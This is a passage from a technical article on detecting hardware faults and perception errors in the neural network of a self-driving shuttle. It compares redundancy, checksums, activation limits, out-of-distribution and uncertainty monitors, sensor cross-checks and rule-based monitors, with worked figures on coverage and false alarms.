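Tedeschi and colleagues split the existing multiplier array in half instead of adding a second one. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of a picture. In redundancy mode, they calculate the same part one clock cycle apart, and a comparator checks every output bit before the result reaches memory. If the outputs differ, the accelerator repeats that part. The control unit is small but critical, so the designers built three copies of it that vote in both modes. The shuttle could use redundancy mode for the trajectory and performance mode for counting empty seats.

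The researchers injected 100,000 simulated faults into the accelerator for each of two common layer types. The unprotected version wrote a wrong result to memory after 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% for the protected version in redundancy mode. Most of the protected version's failures came from faults in its voting and error-correcting circuits. The unprotected rate is higher than the estimates that Li and colleagues collected, at least partly because it includes every fault that produced a wrong number in a layer's output, even if the network's final answer would have stayed the same.

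The protection adds 15% to the accelerator's area. Redundancy mode also cuts throughput by 48% and lengthens the running time of a small image network from about 2.9 to 5.2 milliseconds. For a common layer type with 256 input channels, repeating a faulty part takes 2,430 clock cycles, or about 5 microseconds at 500 MHz, which is short enough that the shuttle wouldn't lose a trajectory. All these figures come from simulations of the design, and a manufactured chip may behave differently.

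In a further experiment, the researchers injected faults into an unprotected control unit. Most of the faults that had an effect produced wrong results, and few made the accelerator hang. A corrupted counter, for example, can make the accelerator skip steps and finish early. A watchdog timer that only checks that the accelerator finishes in time would miss such an error.

### Built-in self-test

In a built-in self-test, a chip feeds stored patterns through its own circuits and compares the outputs with stored correct answers. The test catches a permanent fault in a multiplier whenever the patterns trigger it. A soft error in the arithmetic usually disappears before the test begins, so the test rarely catches it. The main drawback is that the circuits can't run the network while they are being tested.

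Suppose a complete test of the shuttle's accelerator takes 100 milliseconds and the network leaves 10 milliseconds free in every 50. The chip can spread the test over ten 50-millisecond cycles, but a permanent fault may then go undetected for 500 milliseconds, the whole fault-tolerant time interval. The test is more useful before the passengers board, when it can also find latent faults in comparators and other protective circuits.

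Some designs use self-test to find broken multipliers and move their work to spares. Tedeschi and colleagues review two of these designs and consider both too slow to catch soft errors during operation. They also describe a design that tests multipliers whenever they are idle. This adds almost no delay unless a network keeps every multiplier busy, in which case the designers must slow the network down or accept fewer tests.

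### Checksums and counters on messages

The AI computer still has to send the trajectory to the steering and brakes. The sender calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the whole message, and appends it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. A completely garbled message has a 1 in 256 chance of matching an 8-bit checksum and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a 32-bit one. The checksum adds a few bytes to each message and takes very little computing time.

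The sender also numbers its messages, because a checksum doesn't reveal that a message is missing or that an old one has arrived again. If the receiver gets number 7 right after number 5, number 6 has been lost, and if it gets number 5 twice, the sender or the network has repeated it. A 4-bit counter returns to 0 after 15, so the receiver wouldn't detect the loss of exactly 16 trajectories in a row from the numbers alone. In the shuttle, such a loss would last 800 milliseconds, so the receiver also needs a time limit.

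Neither the checksum nor the counter would have caught the backed-up camera queue described earlier, because the old pictures arrive undamaged and in order. A timestamp from the camera would reveal the two-second delay. If the network calculates a wrong trajectory before the sender adds the checksum, the message passes all of these checks.

### Running the network more than once

A designer who can't change the chip can run the network twice on each picture and compare the two trajectories. A soft error that affects the output of one run will usually make them differ. The second run doubles the computing time, so the shuttle's network would have to finish each run in less than 25 milliseconds.

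A permanent fault can produce the same wrong trajectory in both runs, and so can a corrupted weight if both runs read it from the same memory. Two computers with separate memories avoid both problems but double the hardware. With three computers, the shuttle can take a majority vote and keep driving. If two trajectories steer 2 degrees to the left and the third steers 30 degrees to the right, the third is probably wrong. But if all three computers run the same network, voting won't correct the network's own mistakes, such as failing to detect the person lying in the snow.

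Schmedding and colleagues tested a version that triplicates only the weights. Before each batch of images, the software compares the three copies and takes the majority value. This lengthened the running time of three image classifiers by 121% to 299%. Storing the spare copies in a different format reduced the added time to between 2.3% and 4.0%, but increased the extra memory from about 240 megabytes to more than 2 gigabytes.

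### Limits on activation values

The checks so far would work for almost any calculation, but neural networks have regularities that allow checks with less overhead. One is range supervision, in which software records the normal range of activations in each layer and looks for values outside it. This works because the most harmful bit flips create enormous numbers.

Li and colleagues recorded the ranges on representative inputs, widened them by 10%, and detected 92.5% of the faults that led to a wrong classification. They also report a precision of 90.2%, but they calculate it relative to all injected faults, so it isn't comparable with the usual definition of precision as the share of alarms that are justified.

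Geissler and colleagues derived the limits from about 143,000 training images. In each of the three networks, at least 98.9% of silent errors came with out-of-range values. Nearly every alarm caused by a fault in a weight was justified, but with faults in activations, up to 18% of alarms were for images that the network still classified correctly.

After detecting an out-of-range value, the software can replace it and continue. The researchers compared several replacements, and the choice made a large difference. The figures below give the share of pictures that the network misclassified after one bit flip in a weight, with flips only in the sign and exponent bits:

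| Replacement for the out-of-range value | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| The nearest limit | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Zero | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Setting out-of-range activations to zero probably works better than setting them to the nearest limit because an activation at its upper limit still signals a strong feature to the later layers. One corrupted weight affects a whole grid of activations, so the false feature seems to be present across much of the picture. Setting the out-of-range values to zero removes it. With ten corrupted weights, VGG-16 misclassified 53.5% of the pictures when the software used the nearest limit and 0.5% when it used zero.

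The researchers also studied traffic-camera pictures and counted an error as critical if the network mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car or for empty background. Without protection, one flipped bit in an activation caused errors in 2.8% of pictures, and more than three-quarters of those errors were critical. Such faults most often made the network report background, which could cause the shuttle to drive on towards a pedestrian. Setting out-of-range values to zero almost eliminated these errors.

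Range supervision has weaknesses that these results don't fully show. It misses a fault that changes an activation from 3 to 7 if the limit is 45. An unusual but genuine scene, such as low sun on a wet road, might produce activations that exceed limits set from ordinary pictures. Geissler and colleagues also restrict their argument to number formats with eight exponent bits, but many accelerators use 8-bit integers from −128 to 127. A bit flip can change such an integer by 128, half the available range, without taking it outside the normal limits.

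If the software replaces a value without reporting it, the corrupted weight stays in memory and the supervising controller gets no indication of the fault. The shuttle's software should therefore also send a warning and reload the weights.

### Protecting the most important weights

Engineers can also save effort by protecting only the weights that matter most. ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights in its convolutional layers, the layers that slide small grids of weights across the picture. Each 32-bit weight has 496 possible pairs of bits, so there are more than 11 billion ways to flip two bits in a single weight. Engineers can't test them all, so they need a quick estimate of each weight's importance.

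Schmedding and colleagues found that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether a fault in it is critical. When they corrupted the 100 largest weights in ResNet-50, only 4% proved critical, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen weights. They instead multiply each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the network's error, and square the result. A small weight can therefore rank above a large one if its gradient is large enough. Faults in the highest-ranked weights almost always led to misclassification.

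Schmedding and colleagues' software, Aspis, protects the top-ranked weights against double and triple bit flips and leaves single flips to error-correcting memory. The user chooses what share of the weights to protect. Aspis stores redundant data for those weights, so it can correct a fault without repeating the calculation. Schmedding and colleagues report that Aspis protects better than Ranger, a range-supervision method that replaces out-of-range values with the nearest limit, with similar overhead. Their comparison doesn't show whether Aspis would also protect better than a method that replaces those values with zero.

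The ranking also depends on the pictures used to calculate it. If the engineers rank the shuttle's weights using summer pictures, they may fail to protect weights that matter in snow. Because Aspis protects only stored weights, it cannot detect a faulty multiplier. In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2021) protect the calculation instead. They identify the feature maps (the grids of activations that a layer produces) whose corruption does the most harm, and duplicate only the calculations that produce those maps.

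### Comparing successive frames

Consecutive camera images show almost the same scene, so a vehicle's driving software should issue almost the same commands for each. Jha and colleagues use this similarity to run two copies of the software without doubling the computing load. The copies receive alternate images, so each processes only half of them. A monitor then compares the two copies' steering, throttle and brake commands.

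The pictures look alike, but their bits differ. If a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in red, green and blue, 18 of its 24 bits change. This matters for permanent faults because two copies that process identical data on a broken multiplier may make the same mistake, whereas two copies with different data will usually make different ones.

The copies' commands are never exactly equal, so the monitor needs thresholds for the difference between them. The researchers ran simulated drives without faults and recorded the largest difference for each range of speed and acceleration, and similarly for turning. They also averaged the differences over several pictures, because the commands briefly differ more whenever the planned manoeuvre changes, such as from braking to accelerating.

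They then tested the method in three dangerous situations: a car ahead brakes hard, a car cuts in, and two cars collide in front. They injected random soft errors into the GPU and simulated a permanent fault in each of its 171 instruction types. The two-copy monitor detected 87% of the faults that endangered the vehicle, and 87% of its alarms were justified. A monitor that checked a single copy's commands for sudden jumps detected 52% of these faults, and 17% of its alarms were justified. The two-copy monitor never raised an alarm in drives without faults.

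The method needs twice the memory but no additional processor. Its weakness is that each copy receives pictures half as often. The researchers rely on earlier work in which a commercial system drove safely in many situations with 10 pictures a second instead of its usual 30. The shuttle's copies would also receive 10 a second, but the engineers would have to show that this is enough when a child runs into the road.

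Averaging also takes time. The researchers tried windows of 3 to 40 pictures. At the shuttle's 20 pictures a second, a window of 3 takes 150 milliseconds, the same as the three-check option in the earlier time budget, but a window of 40 would take two seconds.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a neural network's work consists of matrix multiplication, and a simple rule of arithmetic can check it. Take

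A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

The product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Its column sums are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. We can also find these sums without calculating the product. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying this pair by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

Suppose a soft error changes the 43 to 47. The first column now adds up to 66, which is 4 too high. Row sums show which row contains the error. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of the product should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The second row now adds up to 97, which is also 4 too high. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and first column, and subtracting 4 restores the 43.

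Column sums alone would miss two errors that cancel out. If the 19 also changed to 15, the first column would add up to 62 again, but both row sums, 37 and 97, would be wrong.

The check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, and calculating the expected column sums takes another million, or 0.1% more. For 10 × 10 matrices, the check adds 10%. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the software must allow a small tolerance. Errors within the tolerance go undetected, but they are rarely dangerous.

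If a particle corrupts a weight in A before the software adds up the columns, the expected sums contain the same error and the check passes. The shuttle's engineers can avoid this by calculating the sums in advance and storing them separately. The check would then cover both the stored weights and the multiplication, but not activation functions or other steps between the matrix products. Tedeschi and colleagues cite an object-detection network that spends about 67% of its time on matrix multiplication, so the remaining third would need other protection.

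### Transformers and newer chips

All the experiments described here in detail used convolutional networks or others of similar age. Many newer systems use transformers, which weigh every part of the input against every other part. Error-correcting memory, lockstep and matrix checksums don't depend on the type of network, so they should work in much the same way for transformers. Engineers would have to measure activation limits and rankings of important weights again, because these vary with the type of network.

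A wrong result is also harder to define when the output isn't a simple label. Tyagi and colleagues consider it an open question what should count as silent data corruption in a language model, since many different answers can be acceptable. Similarly, a flipped bit that moves the shuttle's trajectory by a centimetre is harmless, but the engineers have to decide how large a shift counts as an error.

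These studies include just as few measurements on current automotive chips. The compilation by Li and colleagues includes one object detector from Nvidia's DriveWorks driving software, but describes the probability that a fault reaches its output only as "very low". Tyagi and colleagues estimated that moving the Ethos-U55 from 16-nanometre to 7-nanometre manufacturing would reduce its silent errors by a factor of 3.3 on average, because the flip-flops would be better. Brief disturbances in the logic between the flip-flops become more important as chips shrink and run faster, so newer chips won't necessarily be safer.

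### How far a combination of checks can go

Even a combination of these checks can miss the targets set by the hardware metrics. Suppose the shuttle's AI computer has 1,000 FIT of dangerous faults, 900 in memory and 100 in the processing circuits. Error-correcting memory that covers 99.9% of the memory faults leaves 0.9 FIT. If frame comparison covers 87% of the processing faults, as it did in the simulations by Jha and colleagues, it leaves 13 FIT. The total is 13.9 FIT, or 98.6% coverage, which misses both the 99% target for ASIL D and the hourly limit of 10 FIT.

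Activation limits would help, but how much is hard to predict. The detector of Li and colleagues missed 7.5% of harmful faults. If the activation limits and the frame comparison missed faults independently, about 1% would escape both, and the processing circuits would contribute about 1 FIT. But both checks detect large deviations. A fault that keeps the activations within their normal range may also change the steering too little, or too gradually, to cross the threshold. In the worst case, every fault that the activation limits miss also escapes the frame comparison, and 7.5 FIT remain. Together with the 0.9 FIT from memory, this would leave only 1.6 FIT for the shuttle's cameras, laser scanners, steering and brakes.

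## Detecting when the model's output cannot be trusted

All the hardware checks would pass while the shuttle's network overlooked the person lying in the snow, so a monitor needs other evidence to catch this mistake. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, survey the places where designers have looked for it, and four kinds of check cover most of them:

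| Check | Input | Test | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The picture, or the network's internal values for it | How far is it from the training data? | A distance, with a warning above a threshold | Mistakes on familiar-looking pictures |
| Uncertainty | The model's confidence, or the results of several runs | Is the confidence too low, or the spread too wide? | An uncertainty score | Confident mistakes |
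| Cross-check | Results from two sensors or algorithms | Do they report the same objects? | Consistent or inconsistent | Objects that both miss |
| Rules | Detections, trajectories or commands | Do they obey physical limits and traffic rules? | The broken rule | Wrong outputs that break no rule |

### Comparing the input with the training data

A monitor can first use weather and map data to check whether the system is within its operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which it is designed to work. If the shuttle's domain excludes snow, a thermometer and a precipitation sensor can trigger a warning before the network makes any mistake.

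*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats checking that inputs meet the stated operating conditions as a separate task from detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. For example, the designers of a self-driving shuttle might permit snow and collect thousands of pictures of snowy streets, but none that show a person lying down. A picture that does would meet every stated condition and still be out-of-distribution.

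One way to measure familiarity uses the network's inner layers, which turn each picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, include a distance score of this kind among the methods they compare. The software stores the feature vectors of the training pictures, scales each to length 1, and measures how far a new picture lies from its fifth-nearest neighbour:

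z(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

s(x) = ‖z(x) − z₅(x)‖

Here f(x) is the feature vector of picture x, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and z₅(x) is the scaled vector of the fifth-nearest training picture. The monitor issues a warning if s(x) exceeds a threshold. Because s(x) uses the fifth neighbour, one odd training picture isn't enough to make a strange input look familiar.

With only two features, a new picture might have the scaled vector (0.6, 0.8), and its fifth-nearest neighbour might be (0.8, 0.6). The distance between them is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2², or about 0.28. If another picture had the vector (−0.6, 0.8) and its fifth-nearest neighbour were (0.6, 0.8), the distance would be 1.2. A threshold of 0.35 would accept the first picture and reject the second.

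Real feature vectors are much longer. A million training pictures with 512 numbers each would take about 2 gigabytes, far more than a safety microcontroller can hold. The shuttle's AI computer would therefore have to calculate the score, and a hardware fault there could corrupt both the network and its monitor.

Other methods examine the picture directly. Ordinary image processing can detect water drops, sensor noise or poor lighting, but Ferreira and colleagues find that it misses subtler changes, such as a new kind of object. Another method uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and reconstructs the picture. It has learned to do this only for the training pictures, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. However, two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the autoencoder can accurately reconstruct a picture that the driving network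 misreads.

The distance score has a related weakness. If the shuttle's network cannot distinguish a snow-covered person from a snowdrift, it may give both almost the same feature vector. The distance to the training data is then small, so the monitor gives no warning, although the designers added it for this case.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

Most classifiers already produce a confidence value. The last layer gives each class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For two classes with scores a and b, the confidence in the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). If "empty road" scores 4 and "person" scores 0, the confidence in an empty road is 98.2%. Doubling both scores raises it to 99.97% without any new evidence about the road.

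The confidence is usable only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Softmax doesn't ensure this, and Ferreira and colleagues report that it often makes networks overconfident. Engineers can use test pictures to correct the confidence values, but a correction that works in summer may fail in snow.

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds and normally gives each box a confidence value. If it misses a person altogether, it produces no box, so a monitor has no low confidence value to detect.

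Another approach is to run the model several times with small variations. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software randomly switches off some neurons in each run and measures how much the results differ. Ten runs that all steer between 1 and 3 degrees to the left suggest a stable answer, but if the results range from 10 degrees left to 15 degrees right, the software should warn the supervising controller. The shuttle would have to complete all ten runs within 50 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds per run.

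An ensemble instead compares the outputs of several separately trained networks, which requires running all of them. If none of their training sets included a person lying in the snow, the networks may still agree on the wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, while the approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. They expect progress, but for now the shuttle's designers could justify using uncertainty as one sign of trouble and would struggle to justify relying on it alone.

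### Checking against another sensor

A second sensor can reveal an object that the first detector missed. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare objects found in camera images with objects found by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Two networks, one for each sensor, list the class, size and distance of every object they detect. The monitor uses the vehicle's speed and steering to compute a region of interest around the vehicle and ignores everything outside that region. It then looks for pairs of objects, one from each list, whose class, size and distance differ by less than set thresholds.

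If an object still has no partner when a time limit expires, the monitor reports an inconsistency. The limit allows for sensors that deliver data at different rates, but it also delays the warning. In the shuttle, the limit would have to fit within the 150 milliseconds allotted to detection.

The researchers tested the monitor in three scenarios on a 1:8 scale model car standing still on a laboratory track. When the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy that the stereo camera missed, the monitor reported an inconsistency if the dummy was inside the region of interest and none if it was outside. When both sensors detected a traffic light, the monitor reported agreement. These results show that the monitor's logic works as designed, but they do not measure its detection rate.

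The two channels are also less independent than they appear, because both use the same type of object detector and take their distances from the lidar measurements. A lidar error could therefore put the same wrong distance in both lists. The monitor also reports agreement when both lists are empty, which is correct on an empty road but dangerous if both detectors have missed the same person.

As with combined hardware checks, the benefit depends on how much the misses overlap. If the shuttle's camera network misses 2% of people and its lidar network misses 5%, both networks miss the same 0.1% of people if the misses are independent, but the same 2% if the lidar network misses everyone the camera network misses.

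A simpler algorithm would make an overlap less likely. It could look for any group of laser points more than 20 centimetres above the road in the shuttle's path, without trying to recognise a person. But it would also stop the shuttle for a snowdrift. Ferreira and colleagues make the same objection to emergency braking based on lasers alone, because stopping for every object would make the vehicle much less useful. They add that cross-checks of this kind suit tasks that involve geometry, such as locating objects. A laser scanner can confirm that a traffic sign is there but can't easily confirm what is written on it.

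### Checking the output against rules

Some outputs are wrong whatever the sensors detected. A vehicle on a curve of radius r at speed v accelerates sideways at v²/r. At 50 km/h, a trajectory with a curve radius of 20 metres would require 9.6 m/s², about the acceleration of free fall. If the designers set a limit of 3 m/s², the supervising controller can reject any trajectory with a curve radius below 64 metres at that speed. The check takes one multiplication and one division, which even a small microcontroller can do in far less than a millisecond.

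A monitor needs more information to check traffic rules. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes a monitor that, when a light turns amber, compares the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop with the longest distance from which it can still cross in time. Suppose the shuttle reacts in half a second and the amber phase lasts 3 seconds. With firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 26 metres to stop, and it can cross from up to 42 metres away, so it always has a lawful option. If the designers limit braking to 2 metres per second squared to protect standing passengers, it needs 55 metres to stop. If it is between 42 and 55 metres away when the light turns amber, it can neither stop within that braking limit nor cross in time.

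In the AirSim driving simulator, the monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, and the vehicle broke no traffic-light rules at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. The system detected every relevant light within 76 metres. However, closer than 25 metres it had difficulty distinguishing the relevant signal from those beside it, which shows that a traffic-rule monitor can make perception mistakes too.

Rules can also cover how the output changes over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), which turns requirements written in a formal logic into small monitoring programs. The paper's test rule applied to any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the pedestrian remained there, the network's confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the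 detector's processor time and under 1 megabyte of memory.

FAME was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones involving rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The object detector failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and FAME caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one that it caught, glare from low sun made a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output for 12 frames. FAME flagged the failure because the detector had previously tracked that pedestrian. In both missed cases, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

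The 93.5% mainly measures how well FAME enforces its own rule, because Yang and Wang counted a scenario as a failure when the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. With only 31 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The rule also applies only after the network has recognised a pedestrian, so it would not apply to a person in the snow whom the network never recognised.

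He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, monitor a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The network uses images from wing-mounted cameras to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error. A tool called SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) learns from many simulated runs where the network fails. Engineers use the results to set limits in the rules that a second tool, R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit), checks during operation.

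Several of these rules depend on how long a fault lasts. One raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts about 10 seconds. Another tolerates implausible outputs that last less than 2 seconds, and a third could allow at most three such lapses in 20 seconds. These periods suit an aircraft taxiing below 5 metres per second, but the shuttle travels 28 metres in 2 seconds. R2U2 typically runs once or ten times a second, and the slower rate couldn't meet the shuttle's 500-millisecond limit.

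Analysis with SYSAI also showed that, with a permitted deviation of 40 feet (12 metres), the tracker worked satisfactorily only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier pictures were darker than the training data, and later ones contained the aircraft's own shadow. The engineers could turn that finding into a simple rule based on the time of day. He and colleagues ran all their experiments in the X-Plane flight simulator and did not report a detection rate.

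Designers can also have a model learn what normal commands look like. *AI-Enabled Low-Level Signal Anomaly Detection in Virtualized Electronic Architectures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an observer for the commands that an autonomous shuttle, iseAuto, sends to its actuators. The full design uses a weighted sum of a learned anomaly score and a score for rule violations, such as braking and accelerating at the same time. In such a sum, a low learned score can cancel out a clear violation. For example, if both scores run from 0 to 1 with weights of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6, a definite violation with a learned score of 0 gives a total of 0.5 and triggers nothing.

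The experiment covered the learned part, a small network that reads the steering and throttle signals and their rates of change. The researchers trained it on 320 simulated overtaking manoeuvres and tested it on 80 more. It had to label each frame as an error if position estimates disagreed by more than 1.5 metres, as a warning if they disagreed by more than 1 metre, and otherwise as normal. It recognised 98.63% of the error frames, with a mean delay of 36 milliseconds for the events it detected.

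But it recognised only 2 of the 14 warning frames (14.29%). These frames are the more valuable ones for the shuttle because they come before the error and give the supervising controller extra time. The observer detected all seven main episodes of large disagreement. On a stricter count of nine separate segments, it missed two, one of which lasted 10 frames. At 20 frames a second, that is 500 milliseconds, the shuttle's whole fault-tolerant time interval.

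In these studies, FAME, the traffic-light monitor, the centreline monitor and the command observer were tested only in simulation. The most realistic test of the camera and lidar check used a stationary model car. None of the results show how the monitors would perform on a public road.

### False alarms at 20 checks a second

At 20 checks a second, or 72,000 an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check gives 72 false alarms an hour, which would make the shuttle unusable if each one caused an emergency stop.

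Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more hazards through. Suppose the distance scores of pictures that the network handles safely follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The scores of pictures that it gets dangerously wrong follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 0.40. Because the curves overlap, no threshold separates the two groups completely:

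| Threshold | False-alarm rate per check | False alarms per hour | Dangerous pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 5% | 3,600 | 1% |
| 0.32 | 1% | 720 | 5% |
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 72 | 18% |
| 0.39 | 0.01% | 7 | 39% |
| 0.41 | 0.001% | 0.7 | 60% |

None of these rows is acceptable for the shuttle. Even the last one gives a false alarm about every 80 minutes and misses more than half of the dangerous pictures. The shuttle needs a score that separates the groups better. If the dangerous pictures had a mean score of 0.45 instead of 0.40, a threshold of 0.35 would still give 72 false alarms an hour but would miss only 3% of the dangerous pictures. Requiring several failed checks in a row also reduces false alarms, but the benefit is limited because an unusual scene stays unusual for many frames.

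Dangerous mistakes are also rare, so each alarm is less likely to be real. If the network makes one dangerous mistake every 100 hours and the monitor raises 72 false alarms an hour, there are 7,200 false alarms for each mistake. A supervising controller that acted on every alarm would almost always be responding to a false one.

The published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because they use different units. The command observer's rate was 0.032% per frame, or about 23 false-alarm frames an hour at 20 frames a second. Some of these frames may belong to the same event, so there could be fewer separate alarms. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, and Yang and Wang calculate from this an upper limit of 3.6% per scenario. If a scenario lasted one minute, that limit would allow about two false alarms an hour.

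Showing that false alarms are rare takes a long test. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttle has fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, its engineers would need about 3,000 hours of representative driving without a false alarm.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many false alarms arise because a familiarity check measures only whether a picture is unusual. The shuttle's network may place a purple bus correctly and brake in time, even if the bus is unlike anything in the training data. The network may also miss a pedestrian in an ordinary street on a clear day. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data can be dangerous. They cite their own earlier benchmark, in which most out-of-distribution detectors produced many false alarms and misses when judged by the model's actual mistakes.

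Dario and colleagues add a third category to the operational design domain and the training distribution. They call an input "out of model scope" if the particular model can't handle it acceptably, however familiar the input is. The internal methods can stay the same, but engineers judge the monitor by whether it predicts the model's errors.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. Their monitor compares the internal features of an object detector with those of DINO, a large general-purpose image network. A trained comparison reduces each set of features to a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. A large angle predicts that the detector has missed someone. Unlike the distance score, the comparison was trained on pictures labelled by whether the detector had found every person in them.

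Each monitor then rejected the pictures that it rated as unsafe, with its threshold set to reject 5% of the safe ones. The researchers measured the share of people that the detector found in the remaining pictures:

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to fifth neighbour | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| ViM, another out-of-distribution score | 65.5% | 67.3% | 34.1% | 32.4% |
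| Trained failure prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |

Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the ordinary photographs. The distance score raised this figure by less than one percentage point, which strongly supports the objection to judging inputs by familiarity alone. Failure prediction raised the figure by about 20 points. But on the unfamiliar styles its average lead over the distance score shrank to 1.4 points, and on sketches it did worse than the distance score. A monitor trained on a detector's known failures may miss new kinds of failure, so the shuttle's designers would still have reason to keep a familiarity check alongside it.

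Even the best result falls well short of guaranteeing safety. The detector missed more than 15% of the people in the ordinary photographs that the monitor accepted, although some of those people may have been too far away to matter to a vehicle. The measure also doesn't include how many pictures the monitor rejected in total. At 20 pictures a second, rejecting 5% of the safe ones would cause up to 3,600 false alarms an hour.

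Some designs instead assess the consequences of an unusual input. In the centreline study, a spot of dirt on the lens was harmless in many parts of the picture but risky near the horizon and close to the front wheel. He and colleagues use a map of these regions to weight any obstruction, so that the monitor doesn't shut down the network over a harmless spot. Lin (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predicts the vehicle's future path and checks whether it would break a safety rule. The method adjusts its margin of error as conditions change. Lin tested it on collisions between a small F1Tenth racing car and fixed obstacles, and between a race car and moving obstacles, and reports high recall (the share of real violations detected) with a smaller loss of precision.

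Engineers can also evaluate a monitor better by looking at the consequences. They can run the same simulated journeys with and without it and compare the results. Ferreira and colleagues recommend evaluating monitors within the whole system and describe three measures: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. Suppose the shuttle has 40 dangerous events in 1,000 journeys without a monitor and 8 with one, and the monitor needlessly interrupts 25 other journeys. The safety gain is 32 events, the residual hazard is 8 events, and the availability loss is 25 journeys.

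This comparison counts a detection only if it comes in time to help. Ferreira and colleagues cite a simulated aircraft-taxiing study in which four monitors combined prevented every runway exit the network would otherwise have caused. The shuttle's engineers would also need to know how often such a combination stopped a journey the network would have completed safely.

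## Turning a detected error into a warning

Most of the checks described so far set a single bit on the AI computer when a comparator finds a mismatch or a monitor's score crosses its threshold. The supervising controller runs on another chip and cannot read that bit directly. The warning has to reach it within the 10 ms allowed by the shuttle's time budget, even when the AI computer's main processor has stopped.

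Chip makers build a dedicated circuit to turn detected errors into warnings. Infineon calls it the Safety Management Unit, Texas Instruments calls it the Error Signaling Module, and NXP and STMicroelectronics both call it the Fault Collection and Control Unit. Each unit is wired to checks all over the chip, and it records their alarms and triggers a reaction. According to STMicroelectronics' *Using SPC56EL60x/RPC56EL60x fault collection and control unit (FCCU)* (2015), the unit operates independently of the processor, so it can report a fault even if the processor malfunctions.

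### Recording the fault

A soft error may be gone a few milliseconds after a check catches it. The unit therefore latches the alarm, so the flag stays set after the cause has disappeared. Infineon's TC3xx automotive microcontrollers keep the flags in a register that only a power-on reset clears. *TDA3xx Error Signaling Module (ESM)* (Dhande, Veettil and R, 2016) describes the same design in the TDA3xx, a driver-assistance chip from Texas Instruments.

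Latching the error flag matters most when the chip resets. An uncorrectable memory error often triggers a reset, and the AI computer then restarts with freshly loaded weights and no symptoms. The latched flag survives the reset. Without it, the supervising controller couldn't tell a first restart from a third. Switching the power off clears the flags, so the supervising controller should store its own copy.

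Infineon's unit also accepts alarms from software and gives them the same properties as hardware alarms. This helps an AI controller because checks based on activation limits and distance scores usually run in software, and their alarms would otherwise need a separate route off the chip. But a software check can't raise an alarm if the processor hangs.

The collecting unit can fail too. Infineon splits it into two parts with different designs, clocks and power supplies, and sends power and temperature alarms to both. If the main part doesn't trigger the reaction engineers configured, an "alive" alarm goes to the standby part. For the newer TC4x family, Infineon's *Functional overview* describes two identical safety alarm handlers and an independent standby handler that can signal a fault outside the chip. The standby handler is probably the more valuable backup, because the two identical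 handlers share a design and a power supply.

### Grading the severity

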